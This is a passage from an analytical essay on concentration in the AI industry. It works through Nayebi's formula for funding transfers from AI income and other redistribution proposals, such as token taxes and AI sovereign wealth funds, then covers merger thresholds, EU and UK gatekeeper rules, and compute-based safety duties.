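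Capital requirements are even harder to judge. Du attributes the 63-fold difference between the costs of training GPT-4.5 (340 million dollars) and DeepSeek-V3 (5.4 million) to a more efficient design. But Taboga points out that DeepSeek's cost estimate leaves out earlier research and experiments, and that later analyses have questioned its efficiency claims. The best open-weight models have also become less cheap to use. Running a standard set of tests cost 2,437 dollars with Kimi K3, only 29 percent less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

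A better measure would be the full cost, including failed experiments, of matching a frontier model a year after its release. If that cost fell each year and new companies kept paying it, the market would be moving towards Generic AI or Specialized Frontiers. If the cost rose faster than developers' revenue, even interchangeable models might soon come from only a few companies.

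## Calculations of what redistribution could achieve

If most AI income goes to a few companies, a government can tax that income or own part of it. What this would pay for depends on the size of the income and how much of it the government can collect. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) calculates a funding threshold, which is how productive AI must become before public revenue from it covers a given transfer.

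The transfer in Nayebi's main example is 11 percent of GDP, enough to give every American adult about $12,000 a year. Nayebi uses the transfer as a benchmark rather than recommending it, and the same money could instead pay for tax credits or public services.

### The threshold, term by term

With some of its terms grouped together, Nayebi's formula is

γ* = [b / (Θ × (1 − c) × R₁)]^σ

Here γ* is how productive AI must be on the tasks that machines can do, where 1 is the level of automation before AI. The other terms, with Nayebi's values for the United States, are:

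- b, the transfer as a share of GDP (0.11)
- Θ, public capture, the share of AI capital income that reaches the public (0.145, the effective rate of federal corporate tax)
- c, the share of AI income that goes on running costs and compliance (0.60, informed by outside estimates of OpenAI's margins)
- R₁, the share of GDP that automated capital earns when γ is 1 (about 0.14)
- σ, how easily the economy can substitute one task for another (0.66, where a lower value means it is harder)

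R₁ depends heavily on α, the share of tasks that machines can do, which Nayebi puts at 42 percent. It equals α^(1/σ) × (Aκ)^(1 − 1/σ), where A is general productivity (1.07) and κ is the ratio of capital to yearly output (3.28). That gives 0.42^1.515 × 3.51^−0.515, or about 0.14.

The bracket is then 0.11 / (0.145 × 0.4 × 0.14), or about 13.5, so automated capital would have to earn 13.5 times its starting share of GDP. AI would need to be only about 5.6 times as productive (13.5^0.66), because capital's share rises faster than productivity in this model. Doubling γ multiplies the share by about 2.9 (2^(1/0.66)).

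A smaller transfer of 5 percent of GDP lowers the threshold from 5.6 to 3.3. If running costs take between 50 and 75 percent of AI income, the threshold ranges from 4.8 to 7.6. The threshold is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that machines can do, so it would fall to 2.8 if they could do 84 percent of tasks. Nayebi's range for σ has a smaller effect, giving thresholds between 4.9 and 6.4.

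Governments control public capture more directly than any other term. Raising it from 14.5 to 33 percent multiplies the threshold by (0.145/0.33)^0.66, or 0.58, lowering it from 5.6 to 3.2. If the state captured everything, the multiplier would be 0.145^0.66, or 0.28, and the threshold would be about 1.6. The first 18.5 percentage points of extra capture therefore lower the threshold by 2.4, and the remaining 67 points lower it by only 1.6. Nayebi concludes that a country can get much of the benefit without nationalising AI companies.

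### The limit that productivity cannot raise

The figure of 5.6 requires AI capital income to exceed GDP, which is impossible because that income is part of GDP. With a capture rate of 14.5 percent and running costs of 60 percent, the government receives 0.145 × 0.4, or 5.8 percent, of AI capital income. To collect 11 percent of GDP at that rate, it would need AI capital income of 1.9 times GDP. The formula still gives an answer because it does not cap capital's share at 100 percent.

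At the present American rate, no level of AI productivity could fund the transfer in this way. With running costs at 60 percent, a threshold exists only if capture is at least 27.5 percent. The figure of 3.2 for one-third capture passes this check, but only narrowly, because it requires AI capital to earn 83 percent of GDP. This strengthens Nayebi's main argument that institutions matter as much as technology. It also means that waiting for better AI cannot always replace higher capture, although the formula seems to allow it.

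The result also depends on how AI enters the model. Economists often represent a better machine as if it were more machines. If Nayebi had done this, doubling AI productivity would have *reduced* capital's share from 14 to about 10 percent at the same ratio of capital to output. The tasks that still needed people would have become the bottleneck, so more of the income would have gone to workers. Nayebi instead lets AI raise the weight of automated tasks in the economy, arguing that the usual method would make capability look less important where tasks are hard to substitute. That may be reasonable, but it assumes the growth of capital income that the threshold depends on.

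*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that the split of income depends on whether AI still needs people. If AI remains a tool that people have to use, its share of income falls towards zero as it becomes abundant, and human work keeps a stable share. If AI can do every essential task, the scarce factor is the hardware it runs on, such as computing power and robots, and hardware's share of income rises towards 100 percent. In Nayebi's model, people still do 58 percent of tasks, which looks more like a transitional economy than a fully automated one.

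### Comparing countries

Nayebi also puts other countries' company tax rates into the formula. The last column below adds the largest transfer each rate could fund if AI capital earned the whole of GDP, with running costs still at 60 percent:

| Country | Rate used as public capture | Funding threshold | Largest possible transfer, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 9% | 7.7 | 3.6% |
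| United States | 14.5% | 5.6 | 5.8% |
| Singapore | 17% | 5.0 | 6.8% |
| Sweden | 20.6% | 4.4 | 8.2% |
| Norway | 22% | 4.2 | 8.8% |
| Japan | 29.7% | 3.5 | 11.9% |
| One-third benchmark | 33% | 3.2 | 13.2% |

Of the six countries, only Japan could reach 11 percent. The ranking is unreliable because the American figure is the rate companies actually pay, while most of the others are official rates before deductions. The official American federal rate is 21 percent, which would give a threshold of 4.4, the same as Sweden's.

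Governments can also collect AI income in ways other than company tax. Singapore can spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on its public investments, and Abu Dhabi has several large state investment funds, so both could capture more than the table suggests. The figures leave out shareholders' taxes on dividends and capital gains. Nayebi presents the rates as rough reference points, and no government has yet measured what share of AI income it captures.

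### When competition reduces revenue

A competition authority that broke up a dominant AI company could make the transfer harder to fund. Nayebi extends the formula to a market with a few large sellers, whose profit as a share of output is θ/ε. Here θ is the HHI with shares written as fractions, so a monopoly scores 1 instead of 10,000. The elasticity ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises. The government taxes this profit as well, so it needs less ordinary capital income:

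γ* = [(b / (Θ(1 − c)) − θ/ε) / R₁]^σ

Nayebi sets ε at 1. With equal firms, the formula gives:

| Market | Profit as a share of output | Threshold at 14.5% capture | Threshold at 33% capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 100% | 3.4 | none needed, profit is enough |
| Two firms | 50% | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Four firms | 25% | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Perfect competition | 0% | 5.6 | 3.2 |

These profits are implausibly large. An elasticity of 1 makes a monopolist's profit equal to all output, leaving nothing for wages or other costs. The formula also applies that share to the whole economy's output rather than only to the AI industry's sales. With an elasticity of 4, a monopolist's profit would be a quarter of output and the threshold would be 5.1, the same as for four firms in the table. None of the thresholds in the 14.5 percent column is attainable, because a government that receives 5.8 percent of AI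 income cannot raise 11 percent of GDP from it under any market structure.

Nayebi says the result is not an argument for monopoly, because the formula leaves out consumers, innovation and political power. The practical advice is to strengthen taxation or public ownership at the same time as competition. Even on the formula's generous assumptions about monopoly profit, a competitive market with one-third capture has a lower threshold than a monopoly with today's American capture, so a government could give up the monopoly and still be better off.

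### Why monopoly profit may be too small

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about monopoly profit when they ask whether it could compensate the workers whose wages AI lowers. Their monopoly model divides workers into those AI can replace and those who build AI and are also in demand in other industries.

In the main example, the groups are the same size and earn the same before AI arrives. Businesses begin to adopt AI when its productivity is 1. From then on, the replaceable workers can earn no more than the price of AI that does the same work, so their wages fall as soon as AI improves. The monopolist at first sells little AI, and at a thin margin. While productivity is still close to 1, the workers' loss grows in proportion to the gain in productivity, but profit grows with the square of that gain and is therefore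 much smaller.

Solving the model for several levels of productivity shows how slowly profit catches up:

| AI productivity | Fall in replaceable workers' wages | Profit as a share of output | Share of the workers' loss that profit could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 3% | 37% |
| 4 | 31% | 10% | 77% |
| 5.9 | 38% | 15% | 100% |
| 8 | 44% | 18% | 119% |

Below a productivity of about 5.9, even a tax that took the entire profit would not be enough, and the government would also have to tax the workers who gain from AI. If it could take only a third of the profit, productivity would have to reach about 65. (The similarity between 5.9 here and Nayebi's 5.6 is a coincidence, since the two papers measure productivity on different scales.)

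A partial profit tax leaves the monopolist's behaviour unchanged. The price and output that maximise its profit before tax also maximise what it keeps after tax, so it continues to restrict the supply of AI. A cap that holds the price at the competitive level removes the restriction. Jackson and Kanik say a 100 percent profit tax would do the same, but they have to assume that a company with nothing to gain would choose the competitive output. In practice, it might just as easily stop trying. A price cap avoids this problem but requires a regulator to know the company's costs.

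Restoring competition makes the economy larger, but it initially hurts the replaceable workers more. At a productivity of 5.9, output exceeds its pre-AI level by 42 percent under competition and 31 percent under monopoly. But the replaceable workers' wages fall further under competition, by 59 percent rather than 38 percent, because AI is cheaper. Everyone can be better off only if the government taxes the workers who build AI, whose wages have more than doubled, and gives enough of the money to the replaceable workers. A regulatory brake without redistribution could therefore leave the most exposed workers worse off.

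The two papers differ mainly because Nayebi fixes profit in advance. In Nayebi's formula, a monopolist earns the same share of output however capable AI is, and monopoly never reduces output. In Jackson and Kanik's model, profit starts at zero and must grow with the technology, and a monopolist earns it by restricting supply. Nayebi's transfer to every adult also costs the same share of GDP from the first day, whereas the cost of compensating workers in Jackson and Kanik's model starts near zero. Jackson and Kanik's account of profit is more convincing for the early years, though their example has only two equal groups of workers and leaves open whether the prospect of monopoly profit speeds up AI development.

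### Taxes on AI use and computing power

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill to tax AI use directly, which three members of the House of Representatives introduced in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of the tokens they process or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5 percent, and the money would create jobs in construction, child care and similar work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models.

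Taxes at such rates could help displaced workers, but they would raise far less than Nayebi's benchmark of 11 percent of GDP. A 3 percent tax on AI revenue would raise that much only if AI revenue were more than three and a half times GDP.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would tax tokens only when the final consumer uses them, as a sales tax does. If a bakery pays tax on the AI that plans its deliveries, the tax raises the price of bread and discourages a productive investment. They would tax computing power only at a later stage, when AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use much of it themselves. Human wages and spending would then be too small to tax. In their simplest model of that economy, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent.

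In the tipping models, a tax on holdings could limit a leader's share, while a tax on gains could only delay its growth. A tax on tokens or revenue mostly changes who receives income, because rivals that pay the same rate gain no advantage over the leader. The House bill targets large companies, so it would give smaller rivals an advantage, but of only 2 or 3 percent.

A tax on computing power could slow the leaders more than others, because they use the most. But Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces an activity also raises less revenue, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. They would rather tax capital income in general more heavily. They cite projections in which AI lowers American federal debt in 30 years by 39 to 49 percent of GDP, but leaves it well above today's level in every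 scenario. Debt would fall below its current share of GDP if the government taxed the gains to capital at ordinary income rates. The projections also show that a transfer would have to compete with existing debts for any new revenue.

An AI tax is also hard to draft. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported in May that governments were struggling to define what such a tax would cover. In August, Senator Ron Wyden proposed an excise tax on new data centres, which is easier to define because data centres have a fixed location. Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026) reported that draft language would follow in the autumn.

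### Public shareholdings and wealth funds

A government can own shares in companies and collect part of their earnings instead of taxing profits each year. The largest current proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act of June 2026. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the biggest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in their own stock. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and distribute 5 percent of its value each year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per American.

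The fund would have to be roughly nine times as large to pay for the transfer in Nayebi's example. It might have trouble paying even 1,000 dollars, because a company spending heavily on data centres may pay no dividends, in which case the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5 percent of its holding each year, half the public stake would be gone in about 14 years.

This proposal would change control as well as income, because a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block company decisions. But it would not spread capability among more companies. The commission would own half of each competitor, so it would gain little when one took customers from another and might prefer that they compete less.

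The bill has gone to the Senate Finance Committee. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill would apply to any AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, and it also covers data centres and advanced robotics, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). If a company later issued new shares, for instance to pay its staff, it would owe half of those as well.

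Smaller stakes have some unexpected supporters. In June 2026, President Trump discussed giving the public a share in AI companies, although *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism for it. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was floating a 5 percent stake in each leading company. In Britain, the member of parliament Liam Byrne has called for a national AI dividend fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). A 5 percent stake would redistribute some income but give the public very little control.

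Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil revenue for the long-run benefit of the public, and Nayebi takes it as proof that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into a lasting public asset. The comparison with AI is limited because an oil field cannot move abroad, and the Norwegian state had a claim on the oil before anyone pumped it, whereas AI companies already belong to private shareholders. Norway's fund also holds small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, so it does not depend on the success of a few firms that its own government regulates.

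Growiec and colleagues favour either spreading ownership directly among citizens, which they call universal basic capital, or paying a basic income out of capital taxes. They expect that once AI can do all essential work, only such policies will reduce inequality lastingly. Giving every citizen shares would redistribute ownership of the companies, but millions of small shareholders rarely control what a company does, so its managers would probably keep most of their power.

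### What became of the windfall clause

In 2020, O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. They defined such profits relative to world output. A clause that took effect at 1 percent of that output would begin at more than a trillion dollars of profit a year. Even Nvidia, which earned 65.3 billion dollars in a recent quarter, would be far below that threshold.

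A windfall clause is easy to sign because its threshold is so high that most companies never expect to pay. The high threshold also means the clause redistributes nothing until one company has become enormously rich, and by then the company might be powerful enough to avoid keeping its promise. The clause redistributes income after concentration has occurred and does not change who owns the technology.

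No leading developer appears to have adopted a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest with a cap on its investors' returns, which it gave up when it restructured in 2025. In January 2026, Korinek and Lockwood still listed windfall clauses among the measures that could prepare for an economy with little human work. They value windfall clauses and wealth funds as a kind of insurance, because both pay out most if AI companies do extremely well and cost little if they do not. The public shareholdings under discussion in 2026 would work similarly, but would also entitle the public to part of ordinary profits.

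### Bargaining over data

Taxes and public shares act on income that AI companies have already earned. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes acting earlier, on the information that goes into the models. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A single newspaper has little power to demand payment, because an AI company can train on other newspapers instead. The gains then go to whoever can collect and process the most information, and people have less reason to produce more of it.

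Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate collectively. These organisations could demand payment, reports on how companies use members' data, and limits on what models trained on it may do. Sellers who agree on a price may be breaking competition law, so Vincent and colleagues ask authorities for "safe harbour" rules that permit such agreements. The proposal also requires methods for estimating how much a dataset contributes to a model, and ways to stop companies from taking data without permission.

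Data bargaining could affect who holds AI capability, since the suppliers of an essential input would gain some power over its buyers. An organisation bargaining for the suppliers could, for example, offer small developers better terms than large ones. But if it charged everyone the same price, the richest companies could pay most easily. They have already trained models on data they did not pay for, which newcomers would have to buy. Without special terms for small developers, data bargaining might redistribute income to writers and artists while making the leading companies harder to challenge.

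Vincent and colleagues find two alternatives insufficient: direct regulation and open models. They expect AI companies' political influence to weaken regulation, and they doubt that open models will spread power if the best closed ones stay ahead or if only companies with capital can profit from open ones. Political influence could also weaken their own plan, because the authorities that regulate AI companies would have to grant the safe harbours. They argue for their plan but do not test whether such organisations would win better terms.

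### Profit shifting, lost investment and political capture

Companies can avoid tax by moving profits on paper. Suppose an AI company earns $100 billion from customers in a country with a 21 percent tax, but pays $60 billion of it to a subsidiary in a tax haven for the right to use the model. The country then collects $8.4 billion, so its real capture rate is 8.4 percent. Nayebi proposes taxing such payments as they leave the country, requiring companies to report where their AI income comes from, and coordinating minimum taxes with other governments.

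*Token Taxes*, by Irwin, Wu and Barez, proposes taxing each use of a model at the point of sale, wherever the company keeps its models. This matters particularly to countries that import AI, which cannot tax a developer's home profits. The tax would miss customers who run an open-weight model on their own machines, because they make no purchase. Public shares avoid part of the difficulty, since a shareholder benefits from a company's profits wherever it books them, but only a country with power over the company can demand the shares.

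The Tax Foundation warns that AI and data-centre taxes could drive investment overseas. Korinek and Lockwood argue that, in general, whether a tax discourages investment depends on what the government taxes. If investors would build a data centre for a return of 10 percent and it earns 30 percent, a tax on the extra 20 percentage points, called a rent, leaves it worth building.

Rents are hard to recognise. If two out of three AI ventures earn nothing and the third earns 30 percent, the average return is 10 percent and there is no rent, although the successful company looks very profitable. A government that taxed it heavily without sharing the losses of the other two would discourage investment in all three. If the public takes a stake at the beginning, it shares in losses as well as gains, which may be why Korinek and Lockwood favour arranging public stakes early. Seizing half of a successful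 company's stock would deter future investors, because they would expect it to happen again.

Lower investment also matters differently for concentration than for growth. A tax would act as a regulatory brake if it reduced only the leader's spending on chips, but not if it fell on the whole domestic industry. A tax that slowed every company in one country would help the leaders abroad.

Public ownership also gives a government a financial reason to protect the companies it should regulate. Under the Sanders bill, a merger rule or access requirement that lowered AI companies' value by 10 percent would cost the public fund 700 billion dollars. The companies may want this protection, as Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to become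 profitable. The opposite danger is that politicians use the companies for their own ends. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* reports that the seven commissioners would have sweeping influence over the AI industry and the wider economy.

Under the bill, the president would choose the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Nayebi adds that public funds need clear mandates and public accounts, and cites the Santiago Principles, a set of international standards for sovereign wealth funds. These safeguards make it harder for politicians to misuse a fund, but neither they nor non-voting shares would remove the state's interest in high AI profits. A fund that invested across the whole economy would have much less at stake in AI, but it would also capture less of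 the income that made redistribution seem necessary.

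## Rules in force and the numbers that trigger them

Taxes and public shareholdings mostly change who receives AI income, whereas competition law can act on the lead itself. Officials in the United States, the European Union and Britain decide which companies and deals to scrutinise partly by using numerical thresholds. Judges, lawmakers and officials chose these legal triggers, and none came from a model of when a market tips.

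### American merger presumptions

Under *Guideline 1*, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30 percent of the market. An HHI of 1,800 is roughly where a market goes from six equal firms to five. Companies can rebut either presumption, but the further they exceed the thresholds, the stronger the evidence they need.

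Both HHI thresholds date from the 1982 merger guidelines. The agencies raised them to 2,500 and 200 in 2010, then restored the original figures in 2023, saying that these better reflected the law and the risks. They did not publish the evidence behind that judgement. The 30 percent threshold comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision on a merger of two Philadelphia banks, in which the judges expressly declined to name the smallest dangerous share. That merger would have raised the HHI by roughly 600 points, six times the increase that now counts as significant.

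In February 2025, after a change of government, the new leaders of both agencies confirmed that the 2023 guidelines, including their numerical thresholds, would stay in effect, according to JD Supra's *Here to Stay?*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, quoted in Wohlleben's *The Structural Presumption* (2025), said that guidelines work best when they are stable and that rewriting them is slow and expensive. Guidelines do not bind the courts, however, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) considered it uncertain whether judges would give market structure as much weight as the agencies do.

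Du estimates that in early 2026 the index for the market in running AI models stood at 2,086 and OpenAI had 34 percent of the market. If OpenAI bought a rival with 2 percent, the index would rise by 2 × 34 × 2, or 136 points, to 2,222. Officials would presume harm under the thresholds in the current guidelines but not under those of 2010. If OpenAI instead grew to 60 percent by building better models, the presumption would not apply, because there would be no merger to review.

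### European gatekeepers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) can reach a company that has grown without mergers. It regulates "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. A company has to meet three requirements, and numbers create a presumption that it does:

| Requirement | Presumed to be met if the company has |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and the same service in at least three member states |
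| An important gateway to customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position | Those numbers of users in each of the last three years |

The monetary thresholds are a political compromise between the €6.5 billion and €65 billion that the European Commission proposed in 2020 and the €8 billion and €80 billion that Parliament asked for. The 45 million threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population.

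In exceptional cases, a company can rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, after considering network effects, data advantages, switching costs and whether the company operates in several layers of an industry. It can act before a company's position is entrenched if entrenchment is foreseeable. This assessment is closer than any of the numerical thresholds to a test of whether a lead will grow by itself, but it relies on officials' judgement.

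Gatekeepers have six months to comply with a list of duties. For instance, they may not combine personal data from different services without consent, which could make it harder for them to use data from one popular product to improve another.

The Act covers ten kinds of service, including cloud computing, but does not list AI chatbots separately. A "virtual assistant" under the Act must give access to other services or control devices, which fits an agent that shops and books travel much better than a chatbot that only answers questions. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine. OpenAI would easily meet the market-value threshold, but the Commission would still have to fit the company's product into a category and show that enough businesses use it to reach customers.

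By the end of 2025, the Commission had not designated any cloud service or chatbot. The threshold of 45 million monthly end users suits cloud computing badly, because the customers are mostly businesses and a provider could dominate the market without reaching it. In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the thresholds. It aimed to finish in about a year.

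### Strategic market status in Britain

British law relies less on numerical thresholds. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity if it has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. The CMA has to look at least five years ahead, which is a long time in a market where models become obsolete within months. It can then write rules specific to that company.

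Turnover is only a filter. The company or its group must have a global turnover above £25 billion a year or a British turnover above £1 billion. A minister can change either threshold with Parliament's approval, and the CMA must advise on whether they remain appropriate. Neither threshold measures market share or a lead. A laboratory that had the world's best model but sold little would fall below both thresholds, however it used the model internally.

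The CMA gave Strategic Market Status to Google's search engine and to Apple's and Google's mobile platforms in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*. The fourth investigation, which began in May 2026, covers Windows, Word, Excel, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. The CMA counts more than 15 million commercial users of Microsoft's business software in Britain.

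In October, the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft with Strategic Market Status. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the CMA cited barriers to switching and was also looking at bundling and at Copilot's rivals. If Copilot comes with software an office already uses, a rival assistant has to be enough of an improvement to justify a second contract, and it needs access to the same documents and calendars. Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* mentions easier integration for outside developers as one possible remedy. The CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the statutory deadline for a decision.

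The CMA has been more cautious about cloud computing. In March 2026, it decided not to open similar investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* reports that the two companies had agreed to change their egress fees and make their products work better with others. *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, by the London law firm Macfarlanes, raises the question of whether the CMA is making too little use of its new powers. Voluntary changes can take effect sooner than rules, but companies can reverse them more easily. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) shows that by October it had concluded that further action could improve customers' choice. In November, it began collecting evidence on the tools that cloud developers use.

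### Deals that escape merger control

Merger law usually applies when one company gains control of another, or at least significant influence over it. AI companies have often obtained much of what a merger offers through partnerships, minority stakes or hiring.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed about 13 billion dollars. It supplied most of OpenAI's computing power and built OpenAI's models into its own products. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began examining the partnership in December 2023. In March 2025 it concluded that it could not investigate the partnership as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired "material influence" over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control. The CMA reached this view partly because OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft's data centres. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed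 competition.

The HHI also counts partners as separate firms. Suppose a cloud company sells 10 percent of model use and owns a large stake in a developer that sells 34 percent. A full merger would add 680 points to the index, but the partnership adds none, even if the two companies no longer compete seriously. Economists have devised versions of the index that count partial ownership, but the American presumption does not use them.

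Hiring a company's staff is a less reliable way to avoid merger review. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and paid to license its models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that this was a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

Other deals avoid review because the target sells very little. The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have an EU turnover above €250 million (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*). Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models, has annual revenue of only $150 million. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion, about 86 times that revenue. A buyer that pays so much evidently expects something that current sales don't measure, which could be better products, future profits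 or control over a channel that its rivals need.

The Commission has tried to review deals that fall below the turnover threshold. In 2024, it examined Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides work among AI chips. Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review the deal, and the EU's courts are due to rule in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review purchases of small companies in important positions.

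### Investigations in December 2026

The US Department of Justice is also inquiring into the Hugging Face deal. Bologa describes a concern that Nvidia could gain control of an important distribution channel for AI, or tie the developers who use it to Nvidia's chips through its proprietary CUDA software. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' hardware. European regulators are scrutinising that promise, and ten civil society organisations have asked for a full investigation.

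The HHI presumption is of little use against a merger of Nvidia and Hugging Face. A merger raises a market's HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so the increase is zero if they do not compete in any market. To challenge the merger, officials would have to show how Nvidia could use Hugging Face's platform against rival chipmakers, for instance by making models run better on its own chips.

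The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to most of the industry and now also competes in data-centre chips. Both American inquiries concern companies in or near the hardware layer, where leads seem to last longer than they do among model developers.

European merger control may become more favourable to large deals. The Commission's draft guidelines give more weight to efficiencies, innovation and investment, as lawyers at Slaughter and May explain in Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reported in September that the reforms should be final by the end of the year.

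### Safety duties and training compute

Rules meant to make AI safer can also affect concentration, because compliance costs money. Several apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, applies above 10²⁶ operations and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

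A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Reaching that threshold would take 6.9 million hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, or about 14 million dollars at two dollars an hour.

If the duties cost $5 million per model, they would equal more than a third of the training cost for a company just above the European line, but only 0.5% for a leader spending $1 billion on a training run. Companies below the line pay nothing, which protects small entrants until they try to reach the frontier.

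If the compute threshold stays fixed, rules that lawmakers designed for a few large companies will cover more small ones as computing gets cheaper. When the cost of using chips halves, $7 million will buy enough compute to cross the European threshold. Lawmakers could raise the threshold regularly, but by then a small training run may produce a model as dangerous as the large ones that first worried them. Adding a revenue condition, as California does, spares small companies some of the cost, but it also exempts a low-revenue company with a dangerous model from the related duties. Public funding for tests would avoid this conflict between limiting costs and covering dangerous models.

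These calculations cover only relative costs. If the duties cost $100,000, they would hardly matter to anyone able to train such a model. No one has shown that compute-based duties have kept an AI company out of the market.

### Government access before release

The US government has also gained influence over model releases. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis of October 2026, concludes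 that this amounts to licensing in practice.

The effect of a delay on concentration depends on which developers have to wait. On OpenRouter, where a frontier model's revenue share halves in 12 weeks, a model released 30 days late would start with about 22 percent less share if its rivals launched on time. A delay that applied only to the leading developers would mildly slow concentration, while an equal delay for everyone would give nobody an advantage. There might be no delay if the government ran its tests at the same time as the developer's own.

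A wait before release does not stop a developer from using the model internally, so it could widen the gap between what the leading laboratories have and what everyone else can buy. The wait also gives the government early knowledge of the best models. Whether that is desirable depends on the government, since a state with privileged access to every leading laboratory can also be a form of concentrated capability.

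Government discretion probably favours established companies, which have lawyers, security staff and contacts in Washington. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework works. A newcomer cannot prepare for criteria it has not seen, and outsiders cannot check whether the government treats competitors alike. Published criteria and deadlines would reduce both problems, though some security tests would have to stay secret.

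### An antitrust exemption for slowing down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. AI companies have asked the US government for an exemption so that they can jointly limit how fast they develop AI.

The argument for an exemption is that no laboratory can easily slow down alone. If one paused for three months to make its next model safer while its rivals kept going, its existing model would lose about half its revenue share at the rate seen on OpenRouter. Each leading laboratory would keep roughly the same position if they all paused together. Companies might therefore keep racing even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

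Legal uncertainty could also discourage more modest cooperation. The DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The law firm Cadwalader notes that the agencies are concerned the lack of guidance may deter collaborations that benefit competition. These might include comparing test results or warning each other about an attack.

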